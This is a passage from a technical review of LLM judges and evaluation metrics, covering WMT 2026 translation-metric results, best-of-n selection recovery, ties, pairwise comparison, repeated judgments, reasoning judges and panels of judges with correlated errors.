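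The researchers then had translation experts revise the ten scores and averaged the revised scores to get a standard. An annotator's preference between two translations matched this standard in 54.7% of pairs on average, and the best annotator's matched in 61.3%. Tencent's own LLM judge, *TransRubric*, which lists errors against a rubric before scoring, reached 59.9% and beat seven of the ten annotators. The comparison favours the annotators, since their own scores went into the standard.

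In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues report a similar result for whole systems. Open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters correlated with human ratings better than human annotators did with one another. But matching a single rater doesn't require much accuracy when the rater is right on little more than half of the pairs. TransRubric still disagreed with the standard on four pairs in ten. It was much more consistent than the annotators, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points over ten runs, but not much more accurate.

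### Rating several translations side by side

Contrastive ESA, the protocol that WMT adopted in 2026, is one way to reduce the noise. Raters see several translations of the same source together and score each in steps of 5. They need to read the source only once, and an error in one translation can alert them to the same error in another. A rater's strictness also affects all the translations on the screen alike.

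Zouhar and colleagues found that showing three English–Japanese translations at once cut the time per segment from 78 to 54 seconds. Two raters also agreed best when shown three. Showing two or four reduced the average difference between their scores by only one point compared with showing one.

Seeing translations together could also introduce new biases, and Zouhar and colleagues checked for several. A translation's position on the screen made very little difference. Its score fell by only about 0.2 points when its neighbours resembled it, a drop that could occur if raters looked for the same error in each one. Showing a stronger translation alongside it had a small but consistent effect.

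The layout still affected the order of close systems. The human translation ranked fifth of ten when raters saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three at once. When shown alone, it scored only a point below the systems ranked third and fourth.

### WMT 2026

The results of WMT 2026, announced in October, reversed those of the year before. The task again covered long segments, and the official comparison used eight language pairs, from Czech–German to English–Northern Sámi. The organisers measured same-source agreement with *Pairwise Difference Pearson* (PDP), which, as its name indicates, correlates differences between two translations' metric scores with the differences between their human scores. *Hy-MT3* reproduces these figures from the organisers' findings:

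| Metric or judge | PDP | System level |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, no reference | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no reference | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| spBLEU, a variant of BLEU | 0.566 | 0.885 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| GEMBA with Llama 3.3 70B, no reference | 0.510 | 0.884 |
| BERTScore | 0.496 | 0.858 |
| CometKiwi-22, no reference | 0.426 | 0.724 |

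The best LLM judges now led on single texts as well as on systems, without using references. Tencent ran TransRubric on the same data with Gemini 3.6 Flash and reached a PDP of 0.744, so the rubric added little to the model's result with the organisers' prompt. The choice of model mattered far more. GEMBA with Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, scored below chrF.

Better models are only one of several changes since 2025. Raters used contrastive ESA, which should have made their preferences between translations of the same source more reliable. According to WMT26, the references were also different. They were either machine translations corrected by people or automatically generated translations, whereas people had previously written them from scratch. Such references resemble the output of the systems they came from, which can mislead similarity metrics and may have contributed to BERTScore's low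 result.

The new measure, PDP, is also more favorable to LLM judges. The accuracy measure used in 2025 counted it as an error when a judge gave two translations the same score but the raters preferred one. PDP penalizes such a tie only slightly if the raters' scores are close. Large differences carry the most weight, as outlying systems did in the correlations that Mathur and colleagues examined. A judge that reliably spots a translation in the wrong language can therefore get a high PDP even if it can't rank the good ones. The 2025 data had already shown that LLM judges were good at spotting such translations.

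PDP is close to the within-input correlation ρ. For three translations, the products of the pairwise differences sum to three times the sum of the products of the deviations from the group's mean, and the factor of three cancels in the correlation. If scores and errors were normally distributed, a PDP of 0.736 would mean that when Gemini 3.6 Flash chooses among translations by different systems, it recovers about 74% of the possible gain, as measured by the raters' scores.

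Candidates in best-of-n usually come from one system and are closer in quality than outputs from different systems. If the spread in quality were half as large and the judge's errors stayed the same, the recovery would fall to 48% under the formula for ρ.

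## LLM judges tested on picking the best response, 2024 to 2026

Predicting a selector's gain from its agreement with raters requires assumptions, such as normally distributed errors and no ties. A more direct test is to have a judge choose one response per prompt and measure how good its choices are. Landesberg did this with 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous language models.

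Each prompt had four responses. Two were samples from Llama 3.3 70B, one came from the same model with a different system prompt, and one came from the larger Llama 3.1 405B. An LLM judge scored each response on its own from 0 to 100. The selector kept the response with the highest score and broke ties at random. Each response also had a reference label between 0 and 1, which served as the measure of its true quality.

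| Measure | Judge | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Global correlation | 0.47 | – |
| Within-input correlation | 0.27 | – |
| Pairs with tied scores | 67% | – |
| Top-1 accuracy | 31.6% | 25% |
| Recovery | 21.0% | 0% |

A judge with a global correlation of 0.47, which many developers would accept, found the best response for fewer than a third of the prompts. It gained about a fifth of what a perfect selector would have gained over random choice. The 95% confidence interval for that share is 18.9% to 23.3%, so the low figure isn't due to chance.

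The two correlations differ because most of the variation was between prompts. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels, which leaves 26% and 19% for differences between responses to the same prompt. The global correlation is the sum of a part from each source:

0.53 × √(0.74 × 0.81) + 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19) ≈ 0.41 + 0.06

Here 0.53 is the correlation between the prompt averages, derived from the other figures. If everything else stayed the same, a judge that could not rank responses to the same prompt would still have a global correlation of 0.41, so it would look only slightly worse than the real judge in a validation study.

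Ties made selection harder. The judge used only about 20 different scores, and in 99% of prompts at least two responses shared the highest one, so its gain came mainly from ruling out responses with lower scores. When it scored two responses differently, it agreed with the labels on 67.6% of pairs. Including tied pairs, each counted as half right, lowers this to 55.2%.

A scale with 20 levels does little harm if the judge uses all of it. In a simulation, Landesberg found that rounding continuous scores to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%. But LLM judges tend to give most responses the same few scores. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) analysed a public sample from the same project and found that 61% of the judge's scores were exactly 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1.

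Sood also compared 49 pairs of responses to the same prompt. The judge tied on 12 of the 14 pairs in which both responses came from the same model and system prompt, but on only 2 of the 20 in which one response was deliberately bad. It correctly ordered all 18 untied pairs that had a bad response. It got four of the other eight untied pairs right, no better than guessing, but eight pairs are too few to measure its accuracy.

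Similar scores are good enough to rank whole systems. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, built the data set from five model configurations, the four above and one that gave deliberately bad answers. They ordered 91% of pairs of configurations correctly using only the average of the judge's raw scores over 500 to 5,000 prompts.

### The origin of the scores and labels

A model, not human raters, produced the reference labels. Landesberg took them from the earlier project without describing how they were made, but Landesberg and Narayan write that GPT-5 produced them and that GPT-4.1-nano, a much cheaper model, produced the judge's scores. Sood found the same description in the project's public repository.

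Landesberg names GPT-5 as the judge in the 2026 test and gives its temperature as 0, the setting that makes a model's output least random. But Landesberg and Narayan say this setting wasn't available for GPT-5 when they ran their experiments. Neither paper explains the mismatch.

Other results in the 2026 paper suggest that the main test really used GPT-4.1-nano's scores. In a separate test on 40 prompts, GPT-5 scored responses one at a time and reached a recovery of 79.8%, nearly four times the figure in the main test. When Landesberg tested GPT-4.1-nano against labels from GPT-5.2, it had a global correlation of 0.49 and a within-input correlation of 0.29, almost the same as the judge's in the main test. However, its recovery was only 2%, which doesn't match the main test.

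If the judge was GPT-4.1-nano, the 21% recovery measures how well a small model reproduces a stronger model's choices. It is little evidence of how well GPT-5 judges, and people might have chosen differently from both models. GPT-5 also scored each response only once, at a temperature of 1, so the labels are noisy, which lowers the measured recovery. The variance calculation holds whichever model was the judge.

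### Adding an easy candidate

The main test left out the deliberately bad response to each prompt. When Landesberg included it, the judge looked much better, although its scores for the other four responses had not changed.

| Measure | Four similar responses | With the bad response |
|---|---|---|
| Global correlation | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Untied pairs in the right order | 67.6% | 88.2% |
| Recovery | 21.0% | 67.2% |

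The judge correctly ordered 98.2% of the untied pairs that included a bad response, which raised the average. These responses also raised recovery, because a random choice among five responses picks the bad one a fifth of the time and the judge gets credit for avoiding it. Recovery therefore depends on the pool as well as the judge, and a figure from a pool with some terrible candidates doesn't apply to one where every candidate is decent.

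### Five judges

Landesberg repeated the test with five judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Global correlation | Within-input correlation | Tied pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 25% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 60% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 58% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 61% | 18.6% |

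The choice of judge made a large difference, and GPT-5.2, the newest of the five, did best. Some of its lead may come from preferences it shares with GPT-5, a closely related model that presumably provided the labels here as well.

If quality and errors are normally distributed and scores never tie, recovery should equal the within-input correlation. Across the five judges, this prediction was off by an average of 3.5 percentage points. The largest miss was for Claude Sonnet 4, which recovered 47.7% instead of the predicted 41.7%. Chance could explain all five misses, because this test used a tenth as many prompts as the main test and its confidence intervals should be about three times as wide, or roughly 7 points either way. The global correlation was 11 to 23 points higher than recovery.

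In the main test, recovery was 6 points lower than predicted, which Landesberg attributes largely to ties. But Claude Sonnet 4 tied on nearly as many pairs and did better than predicted. Ties also lower the within-input correlation, so they don't necessarily cause a further shortfall.

The prediction worked less well on some other data. On 300 prompts from RewardBench 2 with four responses each, the within-input correlation was 0.63 and recovery was 87%. On 300 prompts from HelpSteer2 with two responses each, the correlation was nearly the same (0.62), but recovery was only 50%. The within-input correlation is therefore a rough guide to recovery, and anyone with the scores and labels needed to compute it can compute recovery directly.

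Rescaling a judge's scores can raise its global correlation without improving its choices. Landesberg fitted an increasing function from each judge's scores to the labels. Global correlation rose by an average of 23%, but recovery fell by only 0.3 points, because an increasing function never reverses the order of two scores. Letting the function also depend on response length raised recovery by 2.6 points, mostly by breaking ties, but the share of untied pairs in the right order fell by 3.7 points.

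### Comparing responses directly

A judge that gives two responses the same score may still be able to pick the better one when it compares them side by side. Landesberg tested this in several ways, and the results conflicted. The table shows recovery.

| Test | Scoring each response alone | Comparing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two responses, 7,000 pairs | 21.1% | 61.2% |
| Four responses, some comparisons missing, 3,741 prompts | 20.7% | 51.3% |
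| Four responses, all comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini, 100 prompts | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Four responses, all comparisons, GPT-5, 40 prompts | 79.8% | 68.6% |

In the test with 7,000 pairs, direct comparison cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9%. In 3,662 pairs, the responses tied on their scores although the labels favoured one of them. The comparing judge chose a response in 97.9% of these and was right in 78.5%. Over all the pairs, its accuracy ranged from 66.3% for those with close labels to 94.1% for those with labels far apart. The 500 pairs that included a deliberately bad response raised recovery for both methods.

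Landesberg chose among four responses by giving each one credit for the comparisons it won and selecting the one with the most credit. In the test with 3,741 prompts, almost none of the prompts had data for all six comparisons, so Landesberg treats that result as exploratory.

The advantage disappeared when the judge made all six comparisons. Recovery was lower than with separate scores for both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5, although the comparisons used more than twice as many tokens. With four comparisons per prompt, recovery was 14.5% for GPT-4.1-mini and 73.2% for GPT-5, still lower than with separate scores.

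Landesberg concludes that the benefit of comparison depends on the model and the setting, but a difference between judges could also explain the results. The separate scores in the two large tests appear to be the stored ones. If those scores came from GPT-4.1-nano while GPT-5 made the comparisons, the two methods used different models, and GPT-5 had also labelled the responses. The two small tests used the same model for both methods and found no gain.

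The small tests are too noisy to show that comparison is worse. When scoring each response separately, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 26.2% in these tests but 43.6% on the larger sample of 500 prompts. The small tests do show that fewer ties don't guarantee better choices.

### Several responses from one model

Landesberg also ran a 24-prompt pilot of the usual form of best-of-n, in which all the candidates come from one model. Llama 3.3 70B generated four responses to each prompt, GPT-4.1-mini judged them, and GPT-5.2 provided the labels.

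The global correlation was 0.70, higher than in the main test. But 69% of pairs tied, top-1 accuracy was 27.4% and recovery was 2.2%, so the judge did hardly better than chance. The within-input correlation was 0.29, which would predict a recovery of 29%. With so few prompts, the margin of error is probably around 30 points, so the pilot is too small to show whether the judge is useless or moderately useful.

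### Problems with checkable answers

When one model labels responses for another and the two disagree, it is unclear which is wrong. Math problems avoid this because a program can check the final answer. Landesberg used 512 math problems with 32 responses each. Models often solve a problem in some attempts and fail in others, so 70% of the variance in the labels was between responses to the same problem. The global correlation was therefore less inflated, at 0.38 versus 0.30 within problems. Recovery was still only 30%.

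Norman and colleagues' results show that the best judges have nearly solved JudgeBench, on which GPT-4o did little better than chance in 2024. But JudgeBench contains only pairs, and a judge used for best-of-n usually has to choose among more candidates. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called JETTS to test this. It used eight sets of tasks in math, programming and instruction following, and up to eight generators with 6.7 to 72 billion parameters. A program could check most of the answers, and GPT-4 models graded those in two of the sets. Each generator produced one response by greedy decoding and nine by random sampling. Ten judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters then selected one of the ten responses, either by rating each from 1 to 5 or by comparing all 45 pairs.

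Zhou and colleagues measure what a judge adds to the greedy response, which a user could have had without generating the other nine. They define *normalised helpfulness* as

h = (judge − greedy) / (perfect − greedy)

where each term is the average performance of the responses chosen in that way. Suppose the greedy responses solve 60% of problems, a random choice solves 56%, and at least one of the ten responses is correct for 80%. A judge whose choices solve 64% has a helpfulness of 4/20 = 0.2. Its recovery is 8/24, or 33%, because recovery starts from random choice instead of the greedy response.

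If r is the helpfulness of random choice, recovery equals (h − r) / (1 − r). The table applies this formula to some judges' average results. The conversion is approximate because the averages cover tasks and generators with different baselines.

| Selector | Helpfulness | Approximate recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.18 | 31% |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.17 | 31% |
| Best reward model | 0.11 | 26% |
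| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.04 | 19% |
| Greedy response | 0 | 16% |
| Prometheus-2 7B | −0.11 | 7% |
| Themis 8B | −0.15 | 4% |
| Random choice | −0.19 | 0% |

All ten judges beat random choice, but four did worse than always using the greedy response. In these tasks, a judge needed a recovery of about 16% to match the greedy response.

The 70-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Critic was more than four times as helpful as the 8-billion-parameter version, although their accuracy on RewardBench differed by only 4 points. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the smaller judge did well on RewardBench partly because the responses in each pair come from different models, so style or formatting can reveal the better one. Responses from a single generator contain fewer such clues.

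Results also varied by task. Small judges could help large generators with instruction following, but not with math or programming. Large judges helped most with math and instruction following, and no judge reliably improved the generated code. Developers can often run tests on code instead of relying on a judge to work out what it does.

Zhou and colleagues also had judges choose among unfinished solutions. At each step, the generator proposed ten possible next lines, the judge kept the best five, and the generator continued each in two ways. The best judge had a helpfulness of 0.14, compared with 0.20 for the best *process reward model*, a model trained to score single steps of a solution. The judges had not been designed to score partial answers.

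### From pairs to larger sets

A judge that does well on pairs will pick the best response from a larger set less often, even if its scores are just as accurate. Suppose its errors are normally distributed and it scores a sound response above a flawed one 75% of the time. Given one sound response and five equally flawed ones, it gives the sound response the highest score only about 43% of the time, because that response has to beat all five others. Random guessing would pick it 17% of the time.

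Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, measured this drop for judges of research agents, AI systems that search for sources and write a report. They copied records of agents' work and had a language model insert one error into each copy, such as a claim without evidence or a misread search result. Two annotators checked that each altered copy contained the intended error and that the original did not.

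In the basic test, a judge scored the original and one altered copy separately and succeeded only if it gave the original the higher score. The table shows the success rate for errors in the agent's reasoning, in its use of tools such as web search, and in the final report.

| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
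| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 39.5% |

A tie counts as a failure, so these low rates don't mean that the judges did worse than guessing. Qwen3-32B, whose rate was 0%, almost certainly gave the original and the altered copy the same score nearly every time. But the rates do show that the judges, including some that do very well on JudgeBench, often missed an error in a long record. When GPT-5.4 examined individual steps instead of the whole record, its success rate on reasoning errors rose from 37.1% to 55.7%.

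Wang and colleagues then grouped each original with four to seven altered copies. The judge succeeded only if it scored the original above all the copies. Accuracy was lower than on pairs and fell most for the records of the agents' work. It fell less for final reports, which are shorter and easier to compare.

Some of this drop would occur with any imperfect judge, as the example with six responses shows. The test is also stricter than most uses of best-of-n, where several candidates may be good enough. But its candidates are all fluent and nearly identical, which makes selection hard in practice too, because a judge can't rely on style and has to find the error.

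### When few candidates are correct

Generating more candidates makes it more likely that at least one is correct, but on a hard question the correct ones may still be rare. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how well judges work in that case.

In one experiment, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 2,450 medical questions five times each. At least one of the five answers was correct for about 55% of the questions, but a majority vote was correct for only 41%. In another setup, the five copies of the model read and revised one another's answers before a judge made the final choice. This raised accuracy to 42% but used more than twice as many tokens. When the most common initial answer was wrong and a correct one was available, the system still returned the most common one 73% of the time.

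To test the judge separately, Ji and colleagues collected many answers to each of 15,336 multiple-choice questions on subjects ranging from science and medicine to logic puzzles. They call the share of a question's generated answers that are correct its *availability*. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then ranked small sets of candidates by their written reasoning. They measured how often it ranked a correct candidate above an incorrect one, where guessing gives 50%.

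For the questions with the lowest availability, the judge ordered fewer than 50% of the pairs correctly, which is worse than chance. Accuracy rose steeply with availability and reached the midpoint between chance and its highest level at an availability of about 15%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it reached that midpoint only at 29% for multiple-choice questions and 37% for open ones.

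When Ji and colleagues always showed the judge two correct and six incorrect candidates, the pattern hardly changed, with the halfway point at 12%. The difficulty must therefore lie mainly in the questions and the reasoning they produce, rather than in the judge seeing fewer correct candidates when correct answers are rare. If a model nearly always gets a question wrong, its wrong answers probably rest on a convincing mistake, which is likely to fool a judge of similar ability too. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was judging its own answers here, but the same pattern appeared when another model, Mimo v2.5, judged them.

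In best-of-n selection, a judge therefore helps least on the questions where a perfect selector would add the most. Generating 100 candidates instead of 10 may produce the first correct answer to a hard question, but it also produces dozens of wrong answers that the judge may rank higher.

### A judge against a majority vote

When answers are short enough for matching ones to be counted, a majority vote can select a response with less compute than a judge. Ji and colleagues compared the two methods on 81,390 sets of eight candidates from five benchmarks. A random candidate was correct 42.5% of the time, the majority answer 63.8% and the judge's top choice 69.0%. Combining the votes with the judge's ranking gave about 71%.

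| Availability of correct answers | Judge's accuracy minus majority vote's |
|---|---|
| Above 0 but under 12.5% | +6.0 points |
| 12.5% to 62.5% | +7.9 points |
| Over 62.5% but under 100% | −3.2 points |

The judge beat the vote even where correct answers were rare and its ranking was least reliable. A correct answer that appears once in eight candidates almost never wins a vote, so a judge that finds it only occasionally still does better. When most candidates are correct, the vote is usually right, and using the judge instead loses more correct answers than it gains.

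The judge's advantage over the vote also shrank as the set grew, from 13.5 points with two candidates, where a vote can't settle a disagreement, to nothing with 16. In sets of six with exactly one correct candidate, the judge's accuracy was 40.1 points higher than the vote's, so the judge must have picked the correct candidate at least 40% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

The judge's advantage over the vote depended heavily on the model that generated the answers. When Mimo v2.5 generated 16 candidates with its reasoning turned off, the vote was correct 20.3% of the time and the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was correct 57.7% of the time. With Mimo's reasoning turned on, the figures were 61.8% and 64.8%.

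The way Ji and colleagues generated the candidates may have made the vote less accurate. To get more varied reasoning, each prompt asked the model to consider a different answer option. The model could choose another, but a model that doesn't reason first may often have picked the suggested one, which would spread its votes over the wrong options. With ordinary sampling, the judge's advantage over a vote could be smaller.

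## Attempts to make the choice between close candidates more reliable, 2024 to 2026

An LLM judge may give two candidates the same score even when its output probabilities slightly favour one of them. Researchers have tried to use these probabilities to detect small preferences, and to make the preferences more reliable by giving the judge more information, running it again or adding other judges. Some of these methods reduce random error and others reduce bias, and the amount of computation they need varies widely.

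### Finer scores

The remedy that takes the least computation is to replace the judge's most likely score with the probability-weighted mean of its possible scores, as G-Eval did in 2023. For example, two candidates whose most likely scores are both 8 may have means of 7.6 and 8.2.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* compares the two methods for GPT-4o and three small open judges. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the judges scored each response alone and without writing an explanation, using the mean raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

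Nearly all of the gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the mean scores favoured the right response in 72% of these. A tie counts as half right, so breaking these ties should add 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 points, close to the 4.0 measured. Widening the scale to 99 scores did not help the most likely score, which then tied on 20% of pairs.

Computing the mean takes no extra calls to the model, but it requires access to the probabilities. Without them, a user has to estimate the mean from repeated samples and pay for each one. The method also keeps any bias the judge has, such as a tendency to score long answers higher.

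### Scoring candidates together

COMET scores each translation alone, so it can't use the other candidates to spot an error. *COMET-poly* (Züfle, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) adds another translation of the same source to the metric's input. Without references, its Kendall's tau on WMT's 2024 human ratings rose from 0.079 to 0.118 with a randomly chosen extra translation and to 0.127 with the most similar one. Using more than two extra translations brought little further gain.

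Scoring 1,000 translations took 6.9 seconds on one graphics processor, up from 4.4. A version that scores both translations at once took 3.5 seconds per 1,000 scores and reached a tau of 0.113.

These correlations pool all source texts, so they don't measure how much better the metric chooses among candidates for one source. The extra translation helped most when the translation being scored was poor. In the clearest cases, the scored translation had copied the source, changed a number, added an explanation or refused to translate, and the extra one had not. Züfle and colleagues suggest that the extra translation then served as a substitute reference. This could help a selector reject a candidate with a wrong year, an error COMET often misses, but only if the other candidate has the right year. It would help less with two good translations that are worded differently.

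The same information did not help an LLM judge. Llama 3.3 70B with the GEMBA prompt had a tau of 0.199 when it saw one translation and 0.185 when it also saw a similar one.

Showing a judge two responses together can increase its biases. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested separate scoring and direct comparison on MT-Bench and on 319 adversarial pairs from LLMBar. In each adversarial pair, one response follows the instruction and the other looks good but does not. The table shows accuracy.

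| Judge | MT-Bench, separate | MT-Bench, compared | LLMBar, separate | LLMBar, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

Direct comparison was better than separate scoring on ordinary pairs and worse on deceptive ones, although the loss was small for GPT-4o. Ties may explain part of this difference. Jeong and colleagues used the judges' plain scores on MT-Bench but probability-weighted scores on LLMBar, which probably put separate scoring at a disadvantage on MT-Bench.

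The PREPAIR paper also examines the judge's explanations for 100 wrong verdicts on LLMBar. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the bad response but still chose it. To address this, PREPAIR has the judge analyse each response alone, then compare the two with both analyses in view. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on LLMBar rose from 68.0% to 78.1%, the same as when it scored responses separately, but its accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 67.2% to 64.1%. GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed on either benchmark.

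For 16 candidates, PREPAIR takes 16 analyses and 120 comparisons, while scoring each one separately takes 16 calls. The extra computation is hard to justify without a test on similar candidates, especially since Landesberg's results on direct comparison also conflicted.

### Repeating the judgement

Asking the same judge again reduces random error. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how many repetitions it takes to get a stable verdict. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared 29 pairs of good responses 50 times, with the responses in random order. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict.

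The instability was concentrated in about half of the questions, mostly those on coding, writing and reasoning. On that half, 23.6% of verdicts differed from the most common one, compared with 2.9% on the rest. The table shows how many verdicts a majority vote needed for a given probability of matching the result of all 50.

| Questions | 90% probability | 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 11 |
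| Stable | 1 | 3 |
| Unstable | 15 | more than 50 |

Eleven verdicts on every pair of 16 candidates would take 1,320 calls. Repeating only the comparisons whose first few verdicts disagree would take fewer, and Yagubyan also recommends this.

Setting the temperature to 0 removes only some of the variation in LLM judges' verdicts. The share of verdicts that differed from the most common one fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports a similar result for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which compared two models' answers to 50 prompts ten times at temperature 0. Its verdict varied on ten prompts, and on those, a pair of runs disagreed about a third of the time, but the same one of the two models won overall in every run.

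Repeating a judgment 50 times shows only which candidate the judge usually chooses, and that choice may be wrong. Suppose two candidates deserve scores of 8.2 and 8.0, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.6, about what Yagubyan measured on a 10-point scale. The next table shows how often the better candidate gets the higher average score, for an unbiased judge and for one that always adds 0.3 points to the worse candidate, for example because it is longer.

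| Scores averaged per candidate | Unbiased judge | Biased judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 45% |
| 25 | 88% | 28% |
| 100 | 99% | 12% |

Averaging a judge's repeated verdicts removes random error but not bias, so a biased judge gives the wrong verdict more consistently. In Yagubyan's tests, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Repeating the same prompt would not have revealed this.

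Yagubyan also found that the judges often clearly favoured one response in direct comparison, even though their average scores for the two responses differed by only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan concludes that a forced choice can exaggerate very small differences.

The data don't support so strong a conclusion. The significance test compared all the first responses with all the second ones, so opposite preferences on different questions would cancel out. With 50 scores per response and an error of 0.6 points per score, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.12. A gap of 0.36 on a single question would therefore usually reflect a real preference of the judge, though a small and possibly biased one.

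### Reasoning before the verdict

A judge can also use its extra compute to reason before it answers. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small Qwen 3 models that can answer directly or after reasoning at length in writing. They showed the models each RewardBench pair in both orders. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 79.1% accuracy over the four categories when it answered directly. The table compares ways to improve on that.

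| Method | Gain in accuracy, points | Compute, relative to a direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Combining three verdicts | +0.9 | 3.0 |
| Seven worked examples in the prompt | +4.5 | 8.2 |
| A rubric | +4.9 | 1.3 |
| A reference answer by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +6.2 | 1.4 |
| Reasoning | +10.5 | 1.8 |

The figure for the reference answer excludes the compute used to generate it. Reasoning raised accuracy more than ten times as much as repetition did and used less compute, which suggests that most of this judge's errors were not random. In the category of deliberately difficult chat responses, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 78.8%.

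Reasoning also made the judge less sensitive to irrelevant features. Its verdict stayed the same in 91.3% of cases when the responses swapped places, up from 83.4%. Reasoning raised consistency from 73.9% to 83.5% when another model had padded the wrong answer with extra words, but padding still influenced many verdicts.

There were two exceptions. A rubric worked better than reasoning on safety questions (95.3% against 87.7%), probably because those questions depend on specific rules. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on the difficult chat responses even with reasoning.

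These results seem to conflict with *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, which found that having the judge write an explanation before scoring often lowered accuracy. On RewardBench, the explanation cut the average spread of GPT-4o's scores from 10% of the scale to 4%. The scores then depended on a single line of argument, so their mean added little information beyond the most likely score.

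The two studies tested different things, since the Qwen models had been trained to reason at length and the earlier judges wrote only a brief explanation. The explanations also did harm mostly when the judges gave scores, and usually helped when the judges had to name the better of two responses. Someone with an older model and access to its probabilities may therefore get better results without an explanation, while someone with a reasoning model should let it reason.

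### Panels of different judges

Different models might make different mistakes, so a vote among them could correct some of the bias that repetition leaves. How much depends on the correlation between their errors. If k judges have errors of variance v and an average correlation of φ, their average error has a variance of v × (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k. With n independent judges it would be v / n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

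n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors correlate across nine LLM judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6 (1 / 0.39).

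Kohli repeated the test on two similar collections and on RewardBench. The last column shows a prediction for nine judges with the same individual accuracies but independent errors.

| Test | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

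The panel took nine times as many calls as the best judge and never did clearly better. Weighting the judges by accuracy closed little of the gap to the prediction. However, identifying the best judge takes labelled examples. Without them, a panel at least avoids relying on the worst judge alone.

The sentence tests may exaggerate the problem, because Kohli counted a verdict as wrong when it differed from the majority of 100 people. Many of the sentences are ambiguous, and models may share a stricter or looser reading of "contradiction" than those people had. But the correlation was also high (0.44) on RewardBench, where the task is to choose between two responses.

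Newer judges are more accurate but share more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. Their average accuracy was 92%, and their majority vote was right on 93.3% of pairs. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Models from different companies shared errors about as much as Google's Gemini models did with one another.

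Part of that correlation could come from a few mislabeled pairs in the benchmark, since every accurate judge will appear to make the same errors on them. This matters more for judges that are wrong on 8% of pairs than for those wrong on a third. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors changed the correlation little, but they report this for their panel of weaker models.

Adding five small open models to a panel of six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. On RewardBench, the mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 90.0% for the six leading models and 93.3% for the best three. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons where the leading models did much worse, the mixed panel did best, at 71.3%. Variety seems most useful when no single judge is very good. The metric ensemble whose chosen translations beat greedy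 ones in 2024 was also varied.

### How many candidates to generate

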